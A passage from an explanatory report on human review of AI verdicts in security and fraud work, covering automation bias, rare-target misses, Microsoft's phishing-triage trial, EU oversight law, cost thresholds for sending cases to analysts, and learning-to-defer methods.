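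| Public benchmarks or detailed simulations | 65 |
| Limited data, simple simulations or no measurements | 13 |

Six of the nine field studies are peer-reviewed tests of a system with analysts involved. Two others, a company's trial of its own product and a preprint from a single organisation, are weaker evidence. The ninth is the supercomputing centre's count of its alerts, which tested no new system. Four of the nine share at least one author with the survey. None of the 30 studies on linking alerts into a single attack had field evidence.

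### Was reasoning always the useful part?

A blog post from Cisco Talos, the networking company Cisco's security research group, argues that the essential part of threat hunting, the search for attacks that raised no alert, was always reasoning rather than people. Its author wrote a widely used definition of the practice in 2015 that put people in charge, but now says they were the only source of reasoning at the time.

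This argument is persuasive for much of an analyst's work, including some that depends on outside facts. An AI agent with the right access could text the clerk as well as check calendars and change records. Once an analyst writes down that students use Cloudflare tunnels, the AI can take that into account too. The university's analysts could edit the assistant's standing instructions themselves. The organisation still needs people who know these things, but they don't have to review every alert.

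Better reasoning also leaves fewer mistakes for a person to correct. The three-agent system that Tsegai and colleagues tested missed 3% of attack alerts, so even a perfect reviewer could have caught only that 3%. However, another model used as the reviewer may well miss the same attacks. A person is worth adding if they catch enough of them to justify the time it takes to reread dismissed alerts.

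The Talos author would still have people decide what to hunt for and look for unprecedented attacks, because a model's training data cannot include behaviour that nobody has seen. But analysts haven't seen it either, and part of the purpose of reasoning is to go beyond past examples. The author also warns that models tend to accept what they read as true, while attackers lie constantly. This is a real weakness, though people share it, which is why phishing works. None of the studies above compared analysts with current models on attacks new to both, so the case for people is weaker here than it may seem.

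A model can also label alerts, but a detector trained on those labels may learn the model's mistakes. A label is more useful when it draws on information the model did not have, such as what a clerk told the reviewer by phone.

A company can discipline an analyst or a manager, but it cannot hold a model accountable in this way, even if the model can reason. But the company can hold a manager responsible for a rule without having anyone review each case under it. The Talos post recommends deciding in advance what an AI may do on its own, which might include isolating an employee's computer but probably not a production server.

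## When do reviewers fail to catch the machine's errors?

A person who reviews an alert may not notice that the machine is wrong. Suppose an AI system marks a phishing email as harmless, and an analyst who rechecks the email agrees. Her mistake has at least four possible causes. She may have only glanced at the email because the system is usually right, which is called automation bias. She may have been reading emails for three hours and stopped taking them in. She may have found so few attacks among the emails marked harmless that she no longer expected one. Or she may have left such judgements to the system for so long that she has lost the skill to make them. These causes need different remedies. A shorter shift, for example, helps with fatigue but does little about automation bias.

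In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on automated industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited earlier experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She also argued that automation takes away the routine work on which operators practise, but leaves them to deal with unusual failures, which takes more skill. In a SOC where AI closes the easy alerts, junior analysts would have little to learn on before they faced the hard ones.

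The half-hour limit is most relevant to an analyst on the loop, who has to notice a wrong action as it scrolls past. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the older experiments used signals that soon disappeared, whereas a medical scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An email in a review queue also stays until the analyst moves on, but she can still miss an attack, especially if attacks are rare.

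### Missing what is rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in pictures made of overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments with the same pattern in baggage scans, road hazards and mammograms.

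Experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed about 30% of these cancers during normal work. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in a separate session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed a much smaller share of the same cancers.

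Real threats can be rarer still. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from an airport baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Successful attacks made up less than 0.15% of the supercomputing centre's alerts.

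People give up sooner when they expect to find nothing. In the experiments in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, searchers looked at fewer objects per bag and answered "nothing there" faster when threats were rare. People also demand more evidence before calling something a threat. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, attribute most of the misses to this second change, while people's ability to tell a threat from a harmless object stays about the same. The effect resembles raising a detector's threshold, because false alarms usually fall along with recall.

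The effect does not appear in every study. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. Caruso and colleagues also cite experiments on road hazards and blood cells in which rarity had an effect only when people learned after each answer whether they were right. Analysts seldom learn this about the alerts they dismiss, which might protect them somewhat. All these experiments used images, so the numbers may not apply to people reading logs and emails.

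### Following wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* by testing 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice images, they judged ten more in which part of the aircraft was hidden, and had 7 or 10 seconds to answer each time. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

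People changed their answers in 23% of these rounds. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rose to 25% among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

However, changing an answer is a mistake only if the advice is wrong, and these percentages include cases where it was right. Participants also got only 53% of the practice images right, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice.

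Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. On the easier images with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of rounds and the public in 9.0%. When the advice was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following it, compared with 18% for the public, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI.

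The cadets also switched almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, whereas the public hardly distinguished between the two. West Point teaches its students about working with AI, so this is some evidence that training helps. But cadets differ from the public in other ways, and the public took the test three years earlier.

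### The Microsoft trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, ran a similar test on people who do such work professionally. The AI agent in the trial sorts emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

Bono randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts from outside the company to three groups. Each analyst classified 25 real emails as malicious or not, and earned more for being fast and accurate. The 52 analysts in the control group saw the emails in random order and were not told about an AI. Another 56 saw the agent's verdicts and brief explanations, with the emails it called malicious listed first. They knew that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. The other 59 saw the emails in the same order as the second group but did not know that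 an AI had sorted them.

The agent had correctly classified all 93 emails in the original collection, so Bono created errors by reversing the verdict on some emails and attaching a plausible explanation to each. For example, he gave a phishing email that imitated Microsoft 365 the explanation written for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Every analyst's queue contained one attack that the agent had supposedly cleared and one harmless email that it had supposedly flagged.

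The table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the agent. The control group could not see the agent's verdicts, so its figures show how often analysts would have reached that answer anyway.

| Agent's verdict | Same answer, verdict shown | Same answer, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

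Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of the attack emails it had cleared, compared with 17% in the control group. Each analyst reviewed one such email, so about 26 of 56 analysts missed it, compared with about 9 of 52 in the control group. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The reviewers were no more likely to accept a wrong "malicious" verdict, since the gap between 54% and 48% could easily be chance. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did, so they were not simply approving the agent's "malicious" verdicts. One possible reason for the asymmetry, which was not tested in the trial, is that a "malicious" verdict usually points to something an analyst can check, such as a link to a strange domain, while a "harmless" verdict mostly means that the agent found nothing wrong.

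Some of the deference was sensible. The control group wrongly called 35% of the ordinary harmless emails malicious, so an analyst's own suspicion was weak evidence of an attack. Suppose an email has a 5% chance of being an attack after the agent clears it, and the analyst then finds it suspicious. By Bayes' rule, with the control group's error rates, the chance rises to only about 11%. The trial gave four points for catching an attack and one for clearing a harmless email, so calling an email malicious raised the expected score only if the chance of an attack was above 20%. An analyst could therefore score well by going along with the agent. A company might reasonably want her to be more suspicious, because a successful attack can do it far more harm than four false alarms.

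Bono's main interest was productivity. He calculated that analysts who saw only the emails the agent flagged, as they do in the actual product, would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. This figure assumes that the agent makes no mistakes, and it made none on the 93 emails. With 80% precision and recall, closer to what Microsoft measured on larger samples, the gain falls to 5.0 times, and to 3.1 times if 20% of the emails are malicious instead of 12%. Hiding the cleared emails accounts for 78% to 87% of the gain, depending on the scenario, and the verdicts and explanations account for the rest.

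Bono concludes that this gain does not reduce protection, but a trial of this size could easily miss a real loss. The control group found 79% of attacks. Analysts working with the agent would find 88% if the agent made no mistakes and 70% if its recall were 80%. After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono estimates a loss of 4 percentage points in the 80% recall case and reports that it is not statistically significant. However, the estimate is outside the 3-point band that Bono suggested as acceptable. With only 25 emails per analyst, the trial also could not measure fatigue or loss of skill.

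### Should analysts see what the AI has cleared?

Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts caught 54% of the email attacks that it had judged harmless. Bono argues that analysts should not see the emails the agent judges harmless, because reviewing them takes time and analysts tend to agree with the agent anyway. But if those emails were hidden, analysts would catch none of the attacks among them.

Reviewers may also tend to agree with the machine because they are shown its verdict. If so, a company could hide the verdict and still show them the email. The trial's error rates give a rough comparison for 1,000 cleared emails, 50 of which are attacks.

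| What analysts see | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Email and verdict | 27 | about 130 |
| Email only | about 41 | about 330 |

Hiding only the verdict catches the most attacks, but it produces about eight false alarms for each attack caught and requires someone to read all 1,000 emails. The true number of attacks caught might be lower, because 20% of the emails in the control group's queue were attacks. Analysts who knew that only 5% were attacks might miss more of them, as the radiologists did. The 59 analysts who saw the sorted emails without verdicts could have helped settle this, but Bono does not report how many of the cleared attacks they missed.

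Checking some of the emails the agent has cleared may be worthwhile, even though Bono is right that rereading all of them with the verdict attached is a poor use of time. A SOC could mix a random sample of cleared emails into the main queue without labels. Analysts could not defer to the agent because they would not know which emails it had cleared, and the SOC would learn roughly how often the agent misses an attack. The right sample size depends on how cases are divided between machine and person.

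### Which remedies work?

The trial gives only indirect support for having analysts decide before they see the machine's verdict. The control group never saw a verdict, so its 17% miss rate does not show what analysts would do if they saw one afterwards and could change their minds. The aircraft experiments do not show this either, because everyone in them answered first. It would make sense to record the analyst's first answer and send any disagreement with the machine for a closer look. This would take more time and, judging by the control group, produce more false alarms.

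Better evidence supports planted test cases, at least for rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers added 50 test displays and gave feedback after each, the students found more of the Ts in the other displays, with almost no extra false alarms. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the tests. A SOC that plants only fake payroll notices may therefore do little to help its analysts spot a new kind of attack.

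Many countries already require airports to use software that projects images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners when they have found one. Becker and colleagues note that the software's main uses so far are training screeners and checking their performance. Testing for automation bias as well would require pairing planted cases with wrong verdicts from the machine, as in Bono's trial, because a planted attack that the machine correctly flags doesn't show whether the reviewer would have noticed it alone.

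Results for a second reviewer are mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments from 2007 in which neither having people search in pairs nor making them slow down reduced misses of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. Becker and colleagues cite a later study in which double reading did help. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases among mammograms improved detection no more than adding a second reader did.

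A second reviewer is less useful if both people see the same wrong verdict. If two analysts each miss 46% of the attacks that the machine cleared, and their mistakes are otherwise unrelated, both will miss 21%. In the trial, a single analyst who had not seen the verdict missed 17%. Two reviewers who work separately without seeing the verdict should do better than either arrangement, but they would cost twice as much as one reviewer.

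An AI's explanation helps reviewers catch its errors only if it gives them something to check. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) summarises experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. People became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to look up or could see an inconsistency. For a phishing email, the link's true destination is more useful than a paragraph about the sender's professional tone. The university analysts who distrusted their AI assistant until it attached screenshots seem to have wanted evidence they could check.

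Another option is to show reviewers arguments on both sides. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) had 450 people report illegal social media posts and choose which German law each post broke. Some worked without AI, some saw one suggested law with a reason, and some saw arguments for and against several laws. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose more accurately than those who saw a single suggestion. When the AI was right, people who saw a single suggestion worked faster. Reviewers with long queues may not have time to weigh both sides of every case, so this format is better suited to difficult or serious ones.

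### What the law asks of reviewers

Three European laws require human involvement in different ways. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

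The word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR creates a loophole. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* warns that companies can avoid the GDPR's protections by setting up a human review department without seriously considering the technology's risks. Prospect's *Human oversight is crucial for automated decision making* argues that Article 22, properly defined, should also prohibit rubber-stamped decisions, which the ICO already treats as solely automated. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in 2023 when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to grant a loan.

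If a platform removes a user's post or suspends their account, the user can complain to the platform. Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires qualified staff to supervise the decision on that complaint and bars the platform from relying on automated means alone. It does not require a person to review the original removal or suspension, so it helps only users who complain.

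Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override that output and stop the system. A company's phishing filter would not normally count as high-risk.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric features, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to verify the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement where it would be disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the areas where a wrong match can do the most harm. The duties in Article 14 were due to start on 2 August 2026 for these uses, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to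 postpone them to 2 December 2027.

Requiring separate checks is sensible because two people who confer can share a mistake. But both will normally know that the system has proposed a match, so the proposal can bias them both. Article 14 requires awareness of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough. The analysts in Microsoft's trial knew that one in 20 "harmless" verdicts was wrong, and almost half still missed the attack.

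### Can a duty to review do harm?

Green (2021) examined 40 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and found two flaws. First, evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies expect. Second, the policies therefore give a false sense of security and make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can both blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

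Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the case through a democratic process.

Crootof and colleagues warn of a related problem, which they call the "MABA-MABA trap" after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see a weakness in an algorithm and add a person to compensate, as though each would contribute only strengths. But the combination has problems of its own, such as automation bias. They recommend regulating people and machines as one system, as governments do for railways and nuclear reactors, and use the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid.

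Crootof and colleagues list several roles for reviewers besides catching errors, including giving reasons for a decision, treating the affected person with dignity, taking responsibility, slowing a process down and "warm body" roles. A reviewer who rarely corrects the machine may still do some of these well. But if a law does not specify the reviewer's purpose, it is hard to tell whether the reviewer is achieving anything.

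People can oversee algorithms. The analysts in Microsoft's control group caught 83% of the attacks that the agent had supposedly cleared, and the cadets rejected most of the wrong advice they received. How well people do depends on their training, what they see and when they see it. A general duty to include a person does not specify any of these, so Green's objection still applies to many existing rules.

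Green's demand for evidence is practical, though public approval of each system would be slow and unsuited to a private company's SOC. Any organisation that relies on reviewers could run a small version of Bono's trial by planting wrong verdicts and counting how many its reviewers catch. If they miss almost half, requiring a person to approve each verdict protects the organisation much less than it seems to.

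## Which cases should go to a person?

Reviewers take time and make mistakes, so sending them an alert is not always worthwhile. An organisation can instead dismiss the alert or let the system act on it automatically. The best choice depends on how likely the alert is to be a real threat and on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### The cheapest option for each alert

Suppose a missed threat costs a company 10,000, in any currency, and acting against someone harmless costs 500. A review uses 20 worth of an analyst's time. The analyst catches 90% of the threats she reviews and wrongly confirms 5% of the harmless cases. If p is the probability that an alert is a real threat, each option has an expected cost, meaning its average over many such alerts:

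- Dismiss: 10,000 × p
- Act automatically: 500 × (1 − p)
- Review: 20 + 1,000 × p + 25 × (1 − p)

The company pays the 20 every time. The 1,000 comes from the tenth of threats that the analyst misses, and the 25 comes from the twentieth of harmless cases that she acts on.

| Probability of a threat | Dismiss | Review | Act | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 46 | 500 | Dismiss |
| 1% | 100 | 55 | 495 | Review |
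| 5% | 500 | 94 | 475 | Review |
| 20% | 2,000 | 240 | 400 | Review |
| 50% | 5,000 | 533 | 250 | Act |

Dismissing and reviewing cost the same when p is 45 ÷ 9,025, or about 0.5%. Reviewing and acting cost the same when p is 455 ÷ 1,475, or about 31%. Review is cheapest between these limits. For other costs, let M be the cost of a miss, W the cost of a wrong action and R the cost of a review, and let the reviewer catch a share d of threats and wrongly confirm a share f of harmless cases. Then:

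lower limit = (R + fW) ÷ (dM + fW)

upper limit = ((1 − f)W − R) ÷ ((1 − f)W + (1 − d)M)

With the other numbers unchanged, no alert would be worth reviewing if a review cost more than about 405.

At the upper limit of 31%, more than two-thirds of automatic actions would hit someone harmless. Acting automatically above that limit is still better than review because the analyst misses one threat in ten, and each miss is as bad as 20 wrong actions. A less accurate analyst is a reason to automate more cases or find a better analyst. If the analyst never missed a threat, the upper limit would be 96%. If the analyst caught only 54% of threats, as analysts in the Microsoft trial did with the attacks the AI had cleared, the band for review would shrink to between 0.8% and 9%.

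The result also depends on whose losses the company counts. A customer locked out of an account bears much of the harm, so a company that counts only its own help-desk time will set W too low and act automatically too often.

### Turning a score into a probability

If nobody is available to review, the company can only dismiss or act. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) gives the break-even probability for these two options as W ÷ (W + M), which is 4.8% with the costs above. In the paper's example, where a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, it is 9%. Many detectors use a default threshold of 50%, which makes sense only if the two mistakes cost the same.

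These rules need a real probability, and a detector's score often isn't one. Calibration adjusts scores so that, for example, about 5% of the alerts scored at 5% turn out to be real. Chowdhury and Tanvir calibrated two detectors on a public collection of labelled network traffic before applying their threshold. In their simulation, a rule that escalated only alerts with an uncalibrated score of 70% or more missed many more attacks than their threshold did. No analysts took part, so the 70% rule is an assumption about how people behave when they trust a confidence score too much.

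Calibration is hardest at the low end of the band. Only about five in 1,000 alerts at the 0.5% limit are real, so distinguishing 0.5% from 0.2% takes thousands of labelled examples. A detector calibrated on test data with many attacks will also overstate the probabilities in a SOC where attacks are rare.

The base rate can instead go directly into the threshold. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, do this for a detector whose scores form two bell curves of equal width, one for harmless events and one for attacks:

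threshold = (μ₀ + μ₁) ÷ 2 + σ² ÷ (μ₁ − μ₀) × ln η

μ₀ and μ₁ are the average scores of harmless events and attacks, and σ is the spread of each curve. The ratio η is W times the share of events that are harmless, divided by M times the share that are attacks. With the costs above and a 2% base rate, η is 2.45, so the detector should flag an event when an attack is at least 2.45 times as likely as a harmless event to produce its score. The threshold rises when attacks are rarer and falls when misses cost more.

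### When a decision cannot be undone

A wrong action costs more if nobody can reverse it. Locking an account for ten minutes might cost 100, while deleting it and years of files might cost 5,000. With the other numbers unchanged, the band moves as follows.

| Cost of a wrong action | Review is cheapest between |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% and 7% |
| 500 | 0.5% and 31% |
| 5,000 | 2.9% and 82% |
| 50,000 | 22% and 98% |

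The upper limit rises because acting without review requires a higher probability that the alert is real. The lower limit rises because the reviewer wrongly confirms one harmless case in 20. If each of those mistakes costs 50,000, reviewing an alert with a 10% chance of being real does more harm on average than dismissing it.

Few organisations would accept dismissing such an alert, but they can change the options. If two reviewers must both confirm a threat and their mistakes are unrelated, they wrongly confirm only one harmless case in 400. They also catch 81% of threats instead of 90%, and cost twice as much. Even so, the lower limit in the last row falls from 22% to 2%. The company could also take a reversible step first, such as freezing an account while a person decides whether to delete it.

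Sometimes the irreversible choice is to let something through. Brazil's instant-payment system, Pix, completes transfers in seconds, and the paying bank cannot take them back. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pix's recovery scheme returned only 9% of the money in accepted fraud claims in 2025. If a miss costs 50,000 instead of 10,000 and a wrong action still costs 500, review is cheapest when the probability of a threat is between 0.1% and 8%. The system should then both send cases to a person and block payments at lower probabilities.

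### When there are too many cases

The band applies when a reviewer is available for every case in it. If there are too few reviewers, they should take the cases where review saves the most compared with the better automatic option. In the original example, a review saves 45 at a probability of 1%, 381 at 5%, 160 at 20% and about 13 at 30%. Review is most useful near 5%, where dismissing and acting are about equally bad. If the queue put the highest scores first, analysts would spend their time on alerts that the system could have acted on by itself.

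The band also narrows when reviews are scarce. If each review displaces another that would have saved 100, its real cost is 120, and the limits become 1.6% and 24%.

Aljumaily and colleagues modelled limited review capacity in a simulated SOC. Three detectors watch the same systems, and an event raises an alert if any of them flags it. If alerts arrive faster than analysts can review them, the analysts take a random share:

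share reviewed = the smaller of 1 and (review capacity ÷ number of alerts)

final detection = D × (share reviewed × d + 1 − share reviewed)

final false-alarm probability = F × (share reviewed × f + 1 − share reviewed)

The detectors' combined recall, D, is 98.4%, and their false positive rate, F, is 14.3%. The reviewer is assumed to be as accurate as the one in the worked example, with d at 90% and f at 5%. When analysts review 12% of the alerts, the system acts on 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless events. When they review every alert, it acts on only 0.7% of harmless events, but also on fewer attacks, 88.5%.

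Review reduces detection in this model because the system acts automatically on every alert that nobody reviews, so an attack that raises an alert goes unanswered only if an analyst wrongly dismisses it. In many SOCs, an unreviewed alert stays in the queue instead. If the model counted unreviewed alerts as dismissed, review would increase detection with the same numbers.

| Share reviewed | Detection if the rest are acted on | Detection if the rest are dismissed |
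|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.984 | 0 |
| 12% | 0.971 | 0.106 |
| 25% | 0.959 | 0.221 |
| 100% | 0.885 | 0.885 |

In Aljumaily and colleagues' model, the cheapest share of alerts to review is always either zero or as many as capacity allows, because detection, false alarms and total cost all change in a straight line as the share grows. The formulas do not support the paper's conclusion that the best share is somewhere between none and all. With the costs from the worked example and the model's base rate of 2%, acting on every alert without review would cost about 73,000 per 1,000 events, while reviewing them all would cost about 30,000, even counting the extra misses. About 12% of the alerts in the model are real, which is well inside the review band.

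Reviewing some alerts but not all can be best when alerts differ and the SOC chooses which ones to review. The researchers acknowledge that random selection is a simplification and that sorting alerts by score would generally do better. They also assume that automatic responses always succeed and that analysts' accuracy stays constant. The detection rates come from assumed bell curves, not from a working SOC.

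### Learning to defer

So far we have treated the reviewer as a single person with fixed error rates, but real analysts are good at different things. Learning to defer means training a system to decide which cases to handle itself and which to pass to a particular analyst.

The older approach, which dates back to work by the computer scientist C. K. Chow in 1970, is for the machine to pass on the cases it is least sure about. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, explain that this ignores whether a person would do better on those cases. Suppose a model is 60% likely to be right about an odd invoice and 80% likely to be right about an odd login. An analyst is 55% likely to be right about the invoice, but 95% likely to be right about the login because she knows who is travelling. A system that considers only its own confidence sends her the invoice,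 which lowers the chance of a correct decision from 60% to 55%. It should send her the login instead, which would raise the chance from 80% to 95%.

The original method of learning to defer, from 2018, trains two neural networks together. One, the model, judges cases, and the other assigns each case to the model or a person. The training penalty for each case is the model's error if the model decides, or the person's error plus a fixed amount for their time if the person decides. The model can then specialise in the cases assigned to it, because its mistakes on the others are not penalised.

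Leitão and colleagues explain why this is hard to use in fraud work. Training needs a human verdict on every example, but analysts review only a small, non-random share of payments. If the bank declines a purchase, it may never learn whether the purchase was fraudulent. A specialised model is also weak on the cases it normally passes to analysts, so it does badly when analysts are off sick. And if one analyst is the best at everything, the method sends her every case.

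### Fraud experiments with simulated analysts

*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which each analyst could handle only a limited number of cases. The test used a million artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, and 50 simulated fraud analysts. Each analyst made random errors, with a probability that depended on details of the application. Some analysts closely followed the software's score, while others were more likely to reject older applicants by mistake.

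Under the three-way rule, the system declined the applications with the top 5% of scores, sent the next highest-scoring ones to analysts until the analysts had no capacity left, and accepted the rest. The researchers compared random assignment with two methods that predicted each analyst's errors. They ran 300 scenarios with different workloads, absences and teams.

On a combined measure of missed frauds and wrongly declined applications, where lower is better, the software alone scored 918. With a mixed team, random assignment scored between 746 and 768, while the methods that predicted errors scored between 765 and 790. Random assignment did better in every mixed-team setting the researchers listed. They suggest that the training data contained too few frauds for the system to learn who would miss them. But one of the predictive methods beat random assignment when the whole team had simpler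 habits, such as following the software's score.

The group had more success a year later with *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024), which used the same kind of data and teams of nine simulated analysts. One model estimates the probability of fraud, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to be right about each case. The second model needs only one analyst's verdict on each past case, which is what a fraud team normally has. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, to get as many correct decisions as possible without exceeding anyone's workload. It might therefore save the best analyst for cases that the others would probably get wrong.

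The researchers tested six scenarios, combining two alert volumes with three ratios between the cost of a wrong rejection and the cost of a missed fraud. Each scenario had 25 variations. The table gives the results for the middle ratio, in which a missed fraud costs 1 and a wrong rejection costs 0.057.

| Who decides the alerts | Cost per 100 alerts, fewer alerts | Cost per 100 alerts, more alerts |
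|---|---|---|
| Nobody: reject all | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Software alone | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random assignment | 4.00 | 3.50 |
| Earlier learning-to-defer method | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| New method | 3.40 | 3.19 |

The average reduction in cost was 8.4%, roughly the difference between the new method and the earlier one. The new method was clearly better in five of the six scenarios. In the sixth, which had fewer alerts and a very low cost for false positives, it beat random assignment in only 56% of the variations, which could be due to chance. The system learned from about 2,900 past decisions per analyst and did worse with fewer.

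Both experiments show that assigning cases by skill can help if analysts have stable, predictable weaknesses, but not that real analysts have them. The 2024 simulation was designed so that every analyst would do better on average than a policy of rejecting all alerts, so part of the gain from including people came from the design. It also gave the software only about a tenth of the alerts, so it did not test how many cases should go to people.

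Such a system could also distort how managers judge their staff. An excellent analyst might receive the hardest cases and end up with the worst error rate on the team. Alves and colleagues suggest regularly assigning everyone some cases at random, which would allow fair comparisons and provide new training data.

### Queues and deadlines

A daily limit on cases ignores when they arrive during the day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the burden of passing on a case as dependent on the length of the queue. A case sent to an idle analyst takes a few minutes of her time, but one sent to a busy analyst also delays the cases queued behind it. If an attack spreads in minutes, a correct verdict can arrive too late to be useful.

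Zeimarani and colleagues simulated this for Pix. A Brazilian bank may hold a suspicious payment for up to 30 minutes by day or 60 at night. In the simulation, a payment that nobody has reviewed by then goes through. The researchers matched the simulated payments and recovery rates to Brazilian central bank data. They had to assume that a typical review takes six minutes, that analysts catch between 50% and 85% of frauds depending on the type, and that analysts wrongly refuse 3% of genuine payments.

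When reviewers' hours were spread evenly over the day, 52% of alerts under one rule expired before anyone reviewed them. Scheduling the same total hours to follow the daily pattern of payments reduced this to 2%.

The best rule depended on team size. A fixed rule blocked the highest scores automatically and sent everything above a lower threshold to review. A queue-aware rule blocked nothing automatically, but raised its review threshold as the queue grew.

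| | Fixed rule, six analysts | Queue-aware rule, six analysts | Fixed rule, three analysts | Queue-aware rule, three analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts that expired | 2% | 1% | 77% | 12% |
| Victims' money stopped before it left | 57% | 52% | 24% | 40% |
| Victims' money finally lost | 12% | 22% | 32% | 31% |

With six analysts, losses were much lower under the fixed rule. With three, losses were about the same under both rules, but the queue-aware rule stopped far more money before it left the victim's account. Under the fixed rule, banks made up the difference by catching stolen money as criminals moved it on, which works in the simulation because every bank uses the same rule. For a bank adopting a rule on its own, the money stopped at the start is the more relevant measure. The researchers did not test automatic blocking together with a queue-aware threshold, although that combination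 seems the most promising.

### Checking the dismissed cases

A company that closes, without human review, the cases a machine labels "harmless", as in the product Microsoft tested, needs to check a random sample of them. The sample size depends on the miss rate the company wants to detect.

Suppose a share r of the dismissed cases are really threats. The probability that n random checks all miss them is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, that probability has to fall to 5%, so:

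n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r), or roughly 3 ÷ r

| Share of dismissed cases that are threats | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

In the worked example, dismissing a case is the cheapest option when the chance that it is a threat is below 0.5%. If the company checks 598 randomly chosen dismissed cases and finds no threats, it can be 95% confident that the average rate among dismissed cases is below that limit. If it finds one threat, it needs about 950 checks in total, with no further threats, to be equally confident. At 20 each, 598 checks cost about 12,000, slightly more than the cost of one missed threat. A small group of cases could still have a much higher rate than the average, so a company may want separate samples for cases just under the threshold and for new kinds of activity.

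These numbers hold only if the checker makes no mistakes. The analyst from the worked example misses a tenth of threats, which raises the 598 checks to 665. Her false alarms are a bigger problem. If 0.5% of 598 dismissed cases were real threats, she would confirm about three real threats and wrongly flag about 30 harmless cases as threats. The sampled cases therefore need a more careful check than an ordinary review, such as phoning the customer or waiting to see whether anyone reports a loss.

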